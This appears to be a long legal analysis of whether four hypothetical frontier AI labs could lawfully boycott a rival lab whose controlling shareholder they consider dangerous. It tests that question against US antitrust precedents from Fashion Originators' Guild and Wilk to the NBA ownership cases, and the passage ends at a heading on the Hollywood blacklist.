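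If the court accepted a justification, E would propose something milder than a refusal to deal, such as signing a confidentiality contract, letting outsiders audit its security, and keeping X personally away from shared data. A to D would reply that X, with 55% of the votes, could replace the managers responsible for enforcing those promises. E could answer that the labs would be free to stop sharing at the first breach. An independent evaluator could also hold every lab to the same conditions. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) considers a similar design for pauses in development, in which each lab contracts separately with an auditor. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, but warns that it still works somewhat like a joint restraint.

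A to D would not have to show that they chose the mildest possible measure. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges could offer their athletes, the Supreme Court wrote that businesses need not use "anything like the least restrictive means", as the law firm Alston & Bird (2021) noted. The athletes still won, because the NCAA could have kept any benefits with significantly less restrictive rules, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*.

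If neither side has won by then, the court may have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Knobbe Martens' *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* describes the whole inquiry this way. A judge would have no common unit for comparing a 3% rise in model prices with a lower chance of theft. The Court in *Alston* warned against treating the steps as a "rote checklist", so a judge would have some freedom in reaching an answer, and the labs would struggle to predict it.

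### What each act would probably mean for A to D

Pressing cloud providers, chip makers and investors to drop E is the riskiest of the five acts. It matches the description in *Indiana Federation of Dentists* almost exactly, because firms with market power would be pressing suppliers not to do business with a competitor. It also has the traits that Justice Brennan listed, since computing power is essential to E and no joint project would explain the pressure. In *NYNEX*, the Court described a boycott "in the strongest sense" as one in which competitors threaten to withhold business from third parties unless those parties help to injure a rival. A to D would be doing that if they told a cloud provider that it would lose their business unless it dropped E. Asking politely would not make them safe, because Justice Brennan's description of the classic cases included persuading suppliers as well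 as coercing them.

E would also have a good chance under the rule of reason. A lab that loses its computing power soon stops selling, so the harm would be quick and easy to trace. Cutting off capital is nearly as serious, but its effect might be harder to prove, because there are many more investors than large cloud providers and a court would want to know whether others had offered E money on similar terms. The two kinds of pressure would do the most damage together, because E would need investors' money to try to escape a cloud boycott by building its own data centers.

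If A alone persuaded one cloud provider to drop E, the agreement would be vertical, because the two firms would be at different levels of the supply chain. Under *NYNEX*, the per se rule for boycotts would not apply, and E would have to show harm to competition. But if the provider also sold its own frontier models, it would be E's competitor too, and the agreement would look horizontal.

A joint refusal to sell E access to the labs' own models is less likely to be illegal, though still risky. It is further from the classic boycott because A to D would be withholding only their own products and not recruiting anyone else. E develops its own models, so it could probably survive without theirs. E would have a stronger claim if it sold a product, such as a coding tool, whose users expected to choose among several labs' models. It would then be a customer as well as a competitor, and the refusal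 would resemble the dentists' agreement to withhold x-rays. A court might apply quick-look review and ask the labs to justify the refusal immediately.

The legality of cutting E off from threat information depends on how much E needs it, which A to D may not know. The four labs would have exclusive access to the evidence of attacks on them, because nobody else could assemble it. That wouldn't make it essential, since E could monitor its own accounts, hire security firms and get warnings from the government. E would have evidence of harm if it could show that business customers left because its models had become easier to attack or copy. The labs would have a reasonable justification if E had mishandled earlier warnings, because firms share less when they can't trust everyone who receives the information. X's general character would be a much weaker reason.

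Keeping E out of the industry body raises the same issue, because a court would care less about membership than about what comes with it. A body that holds conferences and publishes papers gives its members little that E needs. But exclusion could do serious harm if the body controlled the only useful pool of threat data, or if customers would not buy from nonmembers. A to D could not expect quick approval merely because the body does useful joint work. In *Alston* (2021), the NCAA asked for an abbreviated review, arguing in part that it was a joint venture, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a venture with monopoly power should face the ordinary rule of reason.

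A joint declaration that X is unfit to run a frontier lab would not, by itself, be a refusal to deal. In *NYNEX*, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier holding that even an act of "pure malice" by one competitor against another does not, without more, state an antitrust claim. If the declaration were false, E or X might sue for defamation, the kind of remedy the Court thought better suited than antitrust law to improper business conduct. The labs would face antitrust risk again if they added that no responsible company should supply E. Cloud providers could read that as a request, and E could use it as evidence if they complied.

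The safest refusal, which is not among the five acts, would be an agreement not to co-author research with E. It would be a horizontal agreement, since A to D would all have promised to turn down a competitor. But E could publish on its own or with universities, and its customers would probably never notice. E would lose nothing essential, so the per se rule would not apply, and E would struggle to show any harm to competition under the rule of reason.

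The labels could mislead, though. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes research collaboration that extends well beyond writing papers to joint testing, exchanges of evaluation methods and shared computing power. If A to D pooled computing power for safety testing and customers came to insist on the results, E would lose sales by being left out. A court would then have to treat the exclusion much as it would treat the loss of threat information. E could also argue that a harmless refusal was part of a larger plan, and a memo listing the refusal beside the cloud contracts would support that argument.

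### "We will deal with E again if X leaves"

A to D would probably present this condition as proof of good intentions, arguing that they do not want E's customers and that E could end the boycott in a day. If X left within a week, there might be almost no harm to competition, because E would keep its 15% of sales and go on competing under a new leader.

But the condition works only through the threat of harm. X would give up control because E was losing computing power, investors or customers, and the more X had to fear, the more damage the boycott would do if X refused. A to D can't argue both that the boycott would end quickly because the pressure was severe and that the pressure was mild. Blaming X for the delay wouldn't help them either, because E would have no legal duty to give in and the customers paying higher prices would have had no say in X's decision.

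The condition also goes further than an ordinary commercial demand. If A to D required all buyers of their models to protect passwords, E could comply and still choose its own leader. Here, four competitors would decide who may control a fifth. Even if X left, they would have to judge whether the successor was acceptable and whether X still had influence through friends on the board. They would have an obvious interest in a cautious successor who raised prices rather than one who competed harder than X had. Section 8 of the Clayton Act already guards against this kind of influence by generally forbidding the same person to serve as a director or officer of two large competing companies.

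Aiming at X therefore does not make the agreement less harmful to competition, as long as the labs act against X by refusing to deal with E. The defendants in *Klor's* also described their dispute as private, but the Supreme Court looked at what they had done to the shop. A refusal directed only at X would be different. If A to D agreed not to invite X to their conferences, or not to meet X in person, but dealt with E on the same terms as before, E would lose little and its customers would lose nothing. That would be close to an ordinary personal quarrel, and it would give A to D very little power to make X leave.

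### Who could sue, and for what

A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, a loss caused by the reduction in competition that makes the conduct illegal. The requirement comes from *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). A large company had taken over failing bowling centers, and rival centers sued for the profits they would have made if those centers had closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the takeovers had hurt the rivals by preserving competition. The requirement applies even to conduct that is illegal per se.

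E would usually meet this requirement. The boycott would be illegal because it shut a competitor out of the market, and E's lost sales would result directly from being shut out. E would still have to separate those losses from others. If its sales fell by $2 billion, and $500 million of that came from customers who preferred A's new model, E could not recover the $500 million from A through D. It also could not recover for customers who left because of something X had said.

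X would have a harder time, even though X is the real target. In *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), a union alleged that a contractors' association had pressured landowners and others to hire nonunion firms. The Supreme Court held that the union could not recover damages, even if the association had intended to harm it. The union was neither a consumer nor a competitor in the market that the association had allegedly restrained, other victims were closer to the harm, and the union's losses were hard to measure.

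As a shareholder, X would mostly be claiming E's losses a second time, since the shares fell because E lost business. If E recovered its damages, the shares should recover much of their value, and courts don't want defendants to pay twice for one loss. Unlike other shareholders, X could argue that if it sold its voting control cheaply to end the boycott, damages paid to E would not cover that loss, because the control belongs to X. That loss is real, but X neither buys nor sells frontier models, so a court following the carpenters' case would probably reject the claim.

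X's salary would raise a similar problem, because courts generally treat employees of a boycotted company as indirect victims. The answer might change if A to D also agreed never to hire X, because they would then be restraining the market for X's own labor. In *Radovich v. National Football League* (1957), the Supreme Court let a football player proceed with a suit alleging that the league had blacklisted him after he joined a rival league's team.

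X could use 55% of the votes to elect directors who would make E sue, but would lose that power if the boycott succeeded. E would still own the claim for past losses and would generally have four years to bring it. However, X's successor might prefer not to sue, since E would have just regained its suppliers by giving A to D what they wanted. A to D might also ask E to drop its claims as part of the bargain. The most likely challengers would then be the Justice Department, the FTC, the states and customers. The federal agencies do not have to show antitrust injury.

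Customers of A to D could sue for the extra amount they had paid. If they paid $21 billion but would have paid $20 billion without the boycott, the overcharge would be $1 billion, and the labs would owe three times that, $3 billion, in addition to anything they owed E. The customers would have to prove that E's exclusion, not the cost of better models, caused the increase. They would also need to have bought directly from one of the labs, because under *Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977), those who buy through a middleman generally can't recover damages under federal antitrust law. A company using A's model inside another firm's software would therefore probably have to rely on state law, and many states allow such claims.

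E's customers are in a less certain position. They did not buy from A to D, but they may have lost the product they preferred and paid to move to another. Their best precedent is *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982), in which a patient alleged that her insurer had conspired with psychiatrists to exclude psychologists by refusing to reimburse patients who saw psychologists. She could sue even though the psychologists were the target, because denying her reimbursement was the means of keeping patients away from them. If A to D got cloud providers to drop E, E's customers would lose service as a result of the boycott, not as the means of carrying it out, and A to D would argue that this made the customers' claim weaker than the patient's. The customers would reply that they, like the patient, were buyers in the market that the conspirators had set out to restrain.

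## Can labs defend a boycott by showing that the rival's leader is dangerous?

This defense would probably fail. If E sued, A to D would want to show that X is dangerous and that the boycott protected the public. U.S. courts have refused defenses of that kind since at least 1941, usually without deciding whether the danger was real. A federal appeals court made a narrow exception for doctors in 1983, but the doctors then failed to meet its conditions.

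### Why good reasons have not been enough

In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a boycott that dress manufacturers had organized against copying. The Guild's 176 members complained that other firms copied their designs and sold the copies for less. They had no copyrights or patents on the designs, so they refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who sold to a blacklisted shop. According to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*, the boycott reduced the copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75%.

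The FTC ordered the Guild to stop and declined to hear much of its evidence that the boycott was necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Black described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules and ran its own courts. He added that even if copying were unlawful in every state, manufacturers could not combine to suppress it by restraining trade.

A to D would have trouble distinguishing this case. The lack of an official to judge X would not help them much, because the Guild's members also faced a gap in the law, and the Court did not let them fill it. The two cases would be even closer if the labs' complaint was that X had let E distill their models. The Guild's record also shows why judges distrust private enforcers. The Guild limited its members' discounts, kept them out of retail advertising and helped regulate the days of special sales, none of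 which had much to do with copying. A to D could likewise move from judging X's character to judging E's prices.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to submit low bids and then do inferior work, endangering the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so judges could not ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular industry. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the statute.

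A to D could point out that the engineers objected to price competition in general, while the labs object to one competitor and would go on competing with one another. But the Guild also objected to only one kind of competitor, and it lost. Felstead suggests another distinction, that the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in development. That argument suits a pause better than a boycott of E, because every lab gives something up in a pause, while A to D would give up little in the boycott. They would keep building the technology they fear in X's hands and could expect to win E's customers.

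### What the doctors had to prove

The best precedent for A to D is a case that the main defendant lost. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) formed a Committee on Quackery to contain and eventually eliminate chiropractic, a treatment based mainly on manipulating the spine. Principle 3 of the AMA's ethics code barred doctors from associating professionally with anyone whose methods were unscientific, and in 1966 the AMA labeled chiropractic an "unscientific cult". Doctors referred fewer patients to chiropractors, and hospitals refused to provide chiropractors with x-ray and laboratory services. The hospital accreditation body warned hospitals that they would probably lose their accreditation if they let chiropractors use their facilities.

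Several chiropractors sued in 1976. A jury found for the AMA and its co-defendants after a trial in which the two sides argued at length about whether chiropractic was quackery. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered a new trial because the judge's instructions had let jurors give too much weight to the doctors' motives. But the appeals court declined to apply the per se rule to a profession's ethical rule about scientific method, and it created a defense. If the chiropractors proved that Principle 3 had restricted competition, the doctors could still win by showing that:

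1. they were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of their own patients;
2. the concern was objectively reasonable;
3. it was their dominant motive for the rule and for what they did to carry it out;
4. they could not have satisfied the concern adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

The Seventh Circuit distinguished doctors' concern for "their own patients" from a general concern for public health, and this distinction matters most for the labs. A general concern, "however genuine and well-informed", did not excuse doctors' economic measures against chiropractors. The judges accepted that doctors knew more than most people about whether chiropractic was dangerous, but thought this entitled them only to try to persuade legislators and agencies. A to D also know more than most people about AI, but their fear that X might one day misuse it is a concern for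 the public at large.

The court thought a narrower agreement could be reasonable, such as two or three doctors treating the same patient agreeing to keep a chiropractor out of that patient's care. By the same reasoning, if A and B were building a system together for one hospital, they could probably agree not to bring in E as a subcontractor.

The chiropractors had dropped their claim for damages and wanted only an injunction, so Judge Susan Getzendanner held the new trial in 1987 without a jury. In *Wilk v. American Medical Ass'n* (1987), she found that the AMA's concern was genuine and had been its dominant motive. But the AMA had not proved that the concern was reasonable throughout the boycott. The committee had seen evidence that chiropractors treated some back injuries better than doctors did, and it had not followed this up. By the AMA's own account, chiropractic had also improved,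 probably while the boycott was still going on. The AMA also had not proved that milder measures would have failed. It offered no evidence that it had tried to educate the public instead, or that doing so would have failed.

The Seventh Circuit affirmed her decision in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), but acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions might "cast doubt on the patient care defense's continuing vitality". It did not decide whether the defense survived, because the AMA had failed to satisfy it. A court outside the Seventh Circuit would be free to reject the defense, and any court could decline to extend it from doctors to companies that sell AI models.

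### Social benefits in *Brown University* and *Alston*

Universities did somewhat better with an argument about social benefits. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Brown University*, a summary for law students, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League schools formed the Overlap Group in 1958. They agreed to award financial aid only on the basis of need, and met every year to set the amount for students admitted by more than one of them. When the government sued, the universities argued that without this cooperation they might have to give up need-blind admission, which ignores students' ability to pay, and their campuses would become less diverse. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Breaking the Trust* (1992), the government replied that some of the world's wealthiest schools did not need "collusion" to keep that policy. The trial judge agreed with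 the government.

MIT, the only university that had gone to trial, appealed. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment because the trial judge had not adequately considered MIT's "procompetitive and social welfare justifications". The court said *Professional Engineers* was different because the engineers had wanted to protect customers from choices they would make in a free market, while MIT claimed to be giving needy students a choice that a free market would deny them. MIT and the Justice Department settled before a second trial, so no court decided whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

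A to D could cite the case to ask for a full hearing, but it would not help them much beyond that. The Third Circuit gave weight to the defendants' being universities, while A to D sell models commercially. MIT could also point to buyers who gained, whereas A to D would be taking a choice away from buyers, some of whom prefer E's models.

*NCAA v. Alston* leaves even less room for this defense. The NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its rules served an important noncommercial purpose, keeping amateur sport within higher education. The Court refused, saying it had regularly turned down litigants who wanted special treatment because their restraints served social objectives other than competition, and told the NCAA to take such arguments to Congress. The NCAA could still argue that fans valued amateur sport as a distinct product, because that was a claim about what buyers wanted. *Brown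 University* remains good authority for hearing social arguments of that kind, but relying on it for anything broader would be risky.

### O'Keefe's case for professional standards

Cullen O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, proposes a different route, through professional ethics. AI engineers would agree, through a body comparable to the AMA, not to build unsafe AI. On his reading of the Supreme Court's cases, such a rule could be judged under the rule of reason if a professional body issued it, it did not directly affect price or the level of output, and it sought to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge what they are buying.

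O'Keefe's main support for the last condition is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The Supreme Court held that a quick look was not enough to condemn limits on dentists' advertising, because patients find it hard to check claims about price and quality, and the limits might have protected them from being misled. O'Keefe argues that AI engineers, like dentists, know much more than their clients about whether the product is safe. He also points out that engineers already have safety rules. For instance, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has advised that an engineer may not write software that would understate the pollution from power plants. Apart from *Professional Engineers*, he knows of no antitrust suit against ethical rules for engineers.

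O'Keefe says there is a "colorable" argument for the rule of reason, meaning one that a lawyer could reasonably make, but he does not claim that the agreement would survive that test. The AMA also obtained rule-of-reason review in *Wilk* and still lost. O'Keefe warns, too, that the benefits must go to the engineers' clients. Protecting bystanders from an unsafe system would not count as correcting the market failure, although Felstead expects bystanders to bear most of the risk.

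The condition about output is also open to dispute. O'Keefe concedes that refusing to build something restrains output in a sense, but argues that it does not fix prices to the producers' benefit, which is the usual worry about direct limits on output. Felstead warns that courts could treat an agreement to stop developing models as a plain limit on output, which is illegal per se. The two views may be compatible. If engineers refuse to build any model that fails a security test, buyers can still get as many secure models as they want, but if all the labs stop training new models for a year, buyers must wait for every improvement, including the safe ones. A court would probably look at how much of the market the rule shut down and be suspicious if the engineers' definition of "unsafe" happened to cover only their rivals' products.

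### From a rule about products to a judgment about a person

O'Keefe's argument fits A to D's boycott badly. A to D are companies, and an agreement between companies does not become a professional standard just because they employ engineers. Part of O'Keefe's case for engineers is that they would arguably have no financial interest in refusing to build unsafe AI. But if an engineers' association adopted the ban on E instead, engineers who worked for A to D, and perhaps owned shares in them, would have a financial interest in E's collapse.

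The boycott also has a much more direct effect on output. If E loses its computing power, it can't sell any models, safe or unsafe. The gap in buyers' knowledge is smaller, too. Customers can't easily inspect a model for hidden dangers, but they can read about X's conduct because X is a public figure. If the leaders of A to D know something more, perhaps because they once worked with X, they can publish it.

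Professions sometimes judge people, but they usually judge what the person does or is trained to do. Principle 3 required doctors to avoid those whose methods were unscientific. *Koefoot v. American College of Surgeons* (1987) concerned a rule against "itinerant surgery", in which a surgeon operates and leaves the patient's care to someone who is not fully qualified. A surgeon could comply with that rule by changing how they practiced. The closest example to a judgment on X is an engineering ethics opinion that O'Keefe cites, which held that a civil engineer was not competent to certify that an arms storage room met Army regulations. But that opinion concerned one task, and it did not call for other firms to stop dealing with the engineer's employer.

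The labs could try to turn their worry about X into an industry rule about conduct, such as one that no lab may let one person release a model over the objections of its safety staff. The rule would also apply to A to D, and E could comply by giving an independent committee the final say over releases, even if X kept 55% of the votes. The Supreme Court has written more favorably of safety standards that rest on "objective expert judgments" and that interested competitors cannot bias. A to D might find the rule inadequate because X could later replace the committee. They would then have to explain why the same danger did not arise at any of their own labs that one person controlled.

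### Reasons that a court could weigh

A to D would do better to base their defense on problems that E causes for their joint work or for buyers, and to leave out X's character. Three defenses of this kind are plausible, but none would justify all five acts.

The strongest justification is protecting shared secrets. Suppose the industry body circulates descriptions of weaknesses in its members' models, and X has ordered E's staff to use them to attack competitors. The other labs would stop contributing. That could justify keeping E out of confidential meetings and cutting it off from threat information. It would not justify barring E from the body's public conferences or refusing to sell it model access, because neither gives E access to those secrets.

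A lab that was itself distilling its rivals' models could also misuse pooled data on distillation attacks, learning from it how each lab recognizes a suspicious account and so how to avoid detection. With good evidence that E had been distilling, A to D could defend withholding the data. They might also defend refusing model access, on the ground that a copier needs only one seller, so a refusal by A achieves nothing unless B, C and D also refuse. This is probably their best reason for a joint refusal to sell. But the Guild's members could also have said that copying would continue unless they all acted together, and they still lost. Each lab can limit or close E's account if it finds copying there, and a court would want to know why that was not enough.

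The last reason is buyers' trust. A to D could argue that businesses are reluctant to use AI because they can't tell careful labs from careless ones, and that publicly keeping their distance from E helps businesses choose. The AMA made nearly the same argument when its economist testified that the boycott was a form of "nonverbal communication" that showed patients which practitioners were scientific. The Seventh Circuit found the theory "not unpersuasive in the abstract" but rejected it because the economist had done no studies or surveys to support it. A to D would need evidence that buyers were confused and that the boycott informed them. Even then, the trust argument would best support the public declaration about X, which informs buyers directly. It could also support a certification mark that E could earn, but not a secret agreement not to sell to E, because buyers wouldn't know about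 it.

None of these reasons supports pressing cloud providers, chip makers and investors to drop E. If A to D object that E could spy on them by renting computers in the same data centers, the provider could separate the customers' systems, or a worried lab could move its own work elsewhere.

### Applying the *Wilk* defense to X

Even if a court extended the *Wilk* defense to AI labs, with safety taking the place of scientific method, A to D would have to show a genuine concern for their own customers. The defense could fail on that requirement alone, because a hospital that uses A's model is hardly safer when E loses its cloud contract. The labs could connect the boycott to their customers' safety only where they and E worked together or shared data.

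If the labs got past that, their records from before the boycott would be the best evidence that their concern was genuine. Judge Getzendanner believed the AMA partly because it had also attacked other treatments it thought unscientific, including a supposed cancer cure called Krebiozen. A to D would need to show that they had applied the same standard to everyone, including their own leaders. If B's founder also held a majority of votes and nobody at A, C or D had ever objected, E's lawyers would emphasize that. The judge had doubts about the AMA because it relaxed its policy without first deciding whether chiropractic was scientific. The labs would raise a similar doubt if they resumed dealing with E in return for a legal settlement while X was still in control.

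To show that their concern was reasonable, A to D would need evidence of what X had done. Testimony that X had a malevolent personality would be weak, especially from experts who were hired by X's competitors and had never examined X. Internal records from E showing that X had released a model that failed the company's own safety tests, or had ordered staff to read customers' private files, would be stronger, because a court could check those facts and connect them to a particular risk. A to D would also have to take contrary evidence seriously, which the AMA's committee had not done. They could ask X for a reply, have someone independent review the material, and look at it again every few months. If E gave its safety staff a veto in the second year of the boycott, a concern that had been reasonable in the first year might no longer be.

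E would not have to prove that X was safe. In the AMA's case, the judge declined to say whether chiropractic worked and held only that the AMA had not met its burden of proof. A to D could lose in the same way, without the court deciding whether X was dangerous.

Dominant motive might be the easiest element for the labs to prove, since they can have other motives too. The AMA succeeded on this element even though a member of its committee had once suggested saying that a chiropractor was "stealing" a young doctor's money. A to D would have more to explain, because E's 15% of sales would be valuable to them. They could lose on this element if one of them had made a spreadsheet estimating how many of E's customers each lab would gain.

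The hardest requirement to meet is showing that nothing milder would work. A court would ask why the labs had not withheld only the confidential data, denied E only their most dangerous capabilities, published their evidence or taken it to the government. The labs would have to show that they had tried such measures, or explain convincingly why they would fail. They could make one argument that the AMA could not. A public warning might persuade patients to avoid chiropractors, but the labs would say that it could not stop X from building a dangerous system, and that only removing X from control would. But that danger would threaten everyone, and the Seventh Circuit held that concern for the general public cannot excuse a boycott. A convincing explanation of why milder measures would fail would therefore make it harder for A to D to claim that they were protecting their own customers.

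Evidence about X might still affect an injunction, because judges grant injunctions under the Clayton Act according to traditional principles of equity, which leave them some discretion. A judge who had seen proof that X misused confidential material could refuse to make A to D share it with E again, and order them only to stop pressing suppliers. The court would still have to triple any damages, however dangerous X was.

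## When have industries lawfully shut out people they judged unfit?

Sports leagues have shut out people they judged unfit and won in court. In 1961 a federal judge upheld the NBA's lifetime ban of a player for betting. Later judges rejected antitrust suits by two men whom the league's owners would not accept as partners, and by an owner the league had moved to strip of his team. Hollywood's studios also seem to have escaped any antitrust judgment over their blacklist of suspected communists, though no court appears to have approved it. Labs A to D have more in common with the studios, though they would want a judge to compare them with the leagues.

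### The player who bet on his own team

Jack Molinas joined the Fort Wayne Pistons of the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 1953. The following January he admitted in writing that he had bet on the Pistons to win. He had received about $400 from the betting. The league's president, Maurice Podoloff, suspended him indefinitely under a clause in his contract and a league rule against gambling. Podoloff called him a "cancer on the league" and testified that he would never let Molinas return.

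Molinas sued for $3 million and reinstatement, but in *Molinas v. NBA* (1961) the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed his complaint. Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that every league needs disciplinary rules, and that a rule against gambling was "about as reasonable a rule as could be imagined". Molinas argued that betting on his own team to win was improper but not immoral. The judge answered that it still gave bookmakers inside information, because they could tell from whether he bet if he expected the Pistons to beat the spread or had doubts. Gambling scandals had already shattered public confidence in basketball, so the league could reasonably refuse to reinstate him.

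Kaufman did not ask whether a shorter ban would have been enough, and he left Molinas to prove that the league had acted unreasonably. The American Medical Association had a harder task than the league in *Wilk*, where it had to prove that nothing milder would have worked.

Molinas also complained that league teams and players had refused to appear in exhibition games with him. The judge found no proof that the league or Podoloff had told them to. Several owners, coaches or players might have thought that playing alongside an admitted gambler would bring bad publicity. Molinas went on playing in a smaller league and became a lawyer. He could prove only that the NBA had barred him from its own games, not that it had asked anyone else to shut him out. A to D would go much further if they pressed cloud providers to drop E.

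### The buyers whom the owners turned down

In 1972 two businessmen, Levin and Lipton, agreed to buy the Boston Celtics. The sale needed approval from three-quarters of the NBA's Board of Governors, which had one member from each of the 17 teams. Thirteen governors voted against the buyers and two voted for them. The buyers requested and received a hearing, but the vote did not change.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. Levin testified that the league's commissioner and the president of the Phoenix Suns had told him that the owners disliked his friend Sam Schulman, who represented the Seattle SuperSonics on the board. By Levin's account, the Suns' president called Schulman "a renegade and a rebel" and said the owners expected the buyers to side with him. The league cited its constitution, which forbade one member to control another, and said fans had to believe the teams were really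 competing. Nobody disputed that both buyers were shareholders and officers of the company that ran the SuperSonics.

In *Levin v. National Basketball Association* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled without a trial for the league, which had rejected would-be buyers of the Boston Celtics. Judge Owen thought it didn't matter which explanation for the rejection was true, because neither was anticompetitive. The buyers "wanted to join with those unwilling to accept them, not to compete with them". The public had lost nothing either, since the Celtics had kept playing under other owners and were that year's champions. The buyers relied on a case against an NBA rule that kept players out until four years after their high school class had graduated. The judge found that case different because the rule stopped players from competing with other players for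 jobs.

*Levin* is a short opinion by a trial judge, so other courts need not follow it, and Levin's version of events probably deserved more attention. A "renegade" could be an owner who argues in meetings, or one who cuts ticket prices or pays players more, and antitrust law has good reason to protect an owner who competes that way. If A to D called X a renegade, E's lawyers would ask whether E had been undercutting them.

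### Donald Sterling and the Clippers

In April 2014 the website TMZ published a recording of Donald Sterling, who owned the Los Angeles Clippers through a family trust. The NBA's formal charge described his remarks as expressing "deeply offensive, demeaning, and discriminatory views" about African Americans, Latinos and minorities in general. Sterling alleged that a former friend had recorded him illegally and that someone had apparently altered the statements, but he admitted to the league's investigator that the voice was his. Within days of the recording's publication, the NBA fined him $2.5 million and banned him for life from its games and from running the team.

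On May 18 the league began proceedings to end Sterling's ownership, citing the loss of nearly all the team's local sponsors and a survey of more than 500 Clippers fans that suggested support would collapse if he did not sell. The owners never voted. Sterling's wife, Rochelle, negotiated a sale to Steve Ballmer for $2 billion, and a probate court allowed it.

Sterling sued, claiming that the ban had forced a sale at a low price and cost him at least $600 million, including taxes. In *Sterling v. National Basketball Association* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the antitrust claim. Judge Fernando Olguin held that a lower price and a tax bill were injuries to Sterling, not to competition. He added that the result would be the same even if the NBA's actions had caused Sterling to lose the team, because, as in *Levin*, the team had continued to operate.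 He also doubted that Sterling had lost anything, since the lowest bid for the Clippers was $1.2 billion and no NBA team had previously sold for more than $550 million. A state court had already found no credible evidence that the league had plotted with Sterling's wife to take the team from him.

After the dismissal, Sterling's lawyer said his client would explore his options, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Judge Dismisses Donald Sterling's Case Against Wife, NBA*. The ruling helps a league that wants to remove an owner, but the judge's comments on forced removal were hypothetical because the NBA never held its vote.

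### The golfer whose competitors judged her

Leagues do not always win these cases. Carolina Academic Press' *Teachers Manual* for a law school casebook pairs *Molinas* with the case of Jane Blalock, a golfer whom the women's professional tour suspended for a year after accusing her of cheating. Blalock sued, and in 1973 a federal court in Georgia held the suspension illegal per se. The players on the tour's executive board had imposed it. They stood to gain from her absence because they competed with her for prize money, and no fixed standard limited their discretion. They had first fined her and put her on probation, then changed the penalty to a suspension without hearing from her again.

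The *Blalock* court did not need to decide whether Blalock had cheated. Cheating is at least as good a reason to suspend a golfer as betting is to ban a basketball player. The cases differed because Podoloff did not compete with Molinas, and he applied a written rule to conduct that Molinas admitted. A to D would be in the position of Blalock's fellow players, because they could gain E's 15% of sales just as the players could gain the prize money she might have won.

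### Could independent labs use the leagues' arguments?

An NBA team needs opponents, a schedule and fans who believe the result is honest, so a player who bets can damage the business of every team he plays against. AI labs don't depend on each other this way. Lab A can train, test and sell a model even if Lab E closes.

A to D could reply that labs share a reputation. If one of E's models caused a disaster, frightened customers might abandon frontier models in general, or governments might restrict them all. That could well happen, but banks, airlines and drug makers also suffer from one another's failures. If a shared reputation were enough, firms in almost any industry could vote out a competitor. Even firms that have a genuine joint product can have their agreements challenged, as *American Needle* showed for the football league's logos. Carolina Academic Press' *Antitrust and Sports*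 describes a ruling on the football league's restrictions on moving teams. Because the teams cooperate more widely, the court judged the restrictions under the rule of reason, but it did not exempt them. It urged the league to apply objective standards instead of letting owners vote however they liked.

The leagues could also point to terms that their opponents had accepted or could have read beforehand. Molinas had signed a contract with a gambling clause, and the Celtics' buyers were trying to enter an association whose constitution required a vote. E has made no such promise to labs A through D. One lab could put a term about ownership in its own supply contract, as OpenAI did with Cursor, and enforce it independently. But if A through D wrote a rule among themselves, E would not have consented to it. Molinas also knew what conduct was banned, whereas a rule against "dangerous leaders"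 would not specify any conduct for X to avoid.

A to D would have the most trouble matching the fact that decided *Levin*, which was that the rejected buyers wanted to become the owners' partners, not their competitors. If the four labs owned a data center together, they could probably refuse to sell X a share because they disliked X, since X would be asking to become their partner and E could still compete with them. But E already competes with them, and four of the five acts they are considering would weaken it as a competitor. The Celtics remained in the league whoever owned them, whereas if the boycott put E out of business, customers would have four large labs to choose from instead of five.

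A to D could find some support in *Sterling*. They might say that they, too, only want to replace one owner with another, and that E would keep selling models just as the Clippers kept playing. But the NBA had a procedure for removing an owner while the team stayed in the league, so its owners did not need to cut off the team's electricity or persuade its landlord to evict it. A to D have no vote in E, and their boycott works only by harming it.

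Sterling's best precedent was *Sullivan v. National Football League* (1994), in which a federal appeals court found enough evidence that the league's ban on selling shares in teams to the public had lowered the price of teams. Judge Olguin distinguished a policy against a whole type of ownership from a decision about one owner, which has little effect on the market. A to D might try to make their boycott look fairer by refusing to deal with any lab that a founder controls. That rule would treat everyone alike, but it could also make it harder for new labs to raise money, because many founders want to keep control, so it would look more like the policy in *Sullivan*.

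No judge in the three NBA cases had to decide what sort of person the plaintiff was. Molinas had admitted his bets, the Celtics' buyers did not deny their ties to Seattle, and Sterling had admitted that the recorded voice was his. A to D, by contrast, are relying on a prediction about what X might do, which X can deny but cannot easily disprove.

### The Hollywood blacklist

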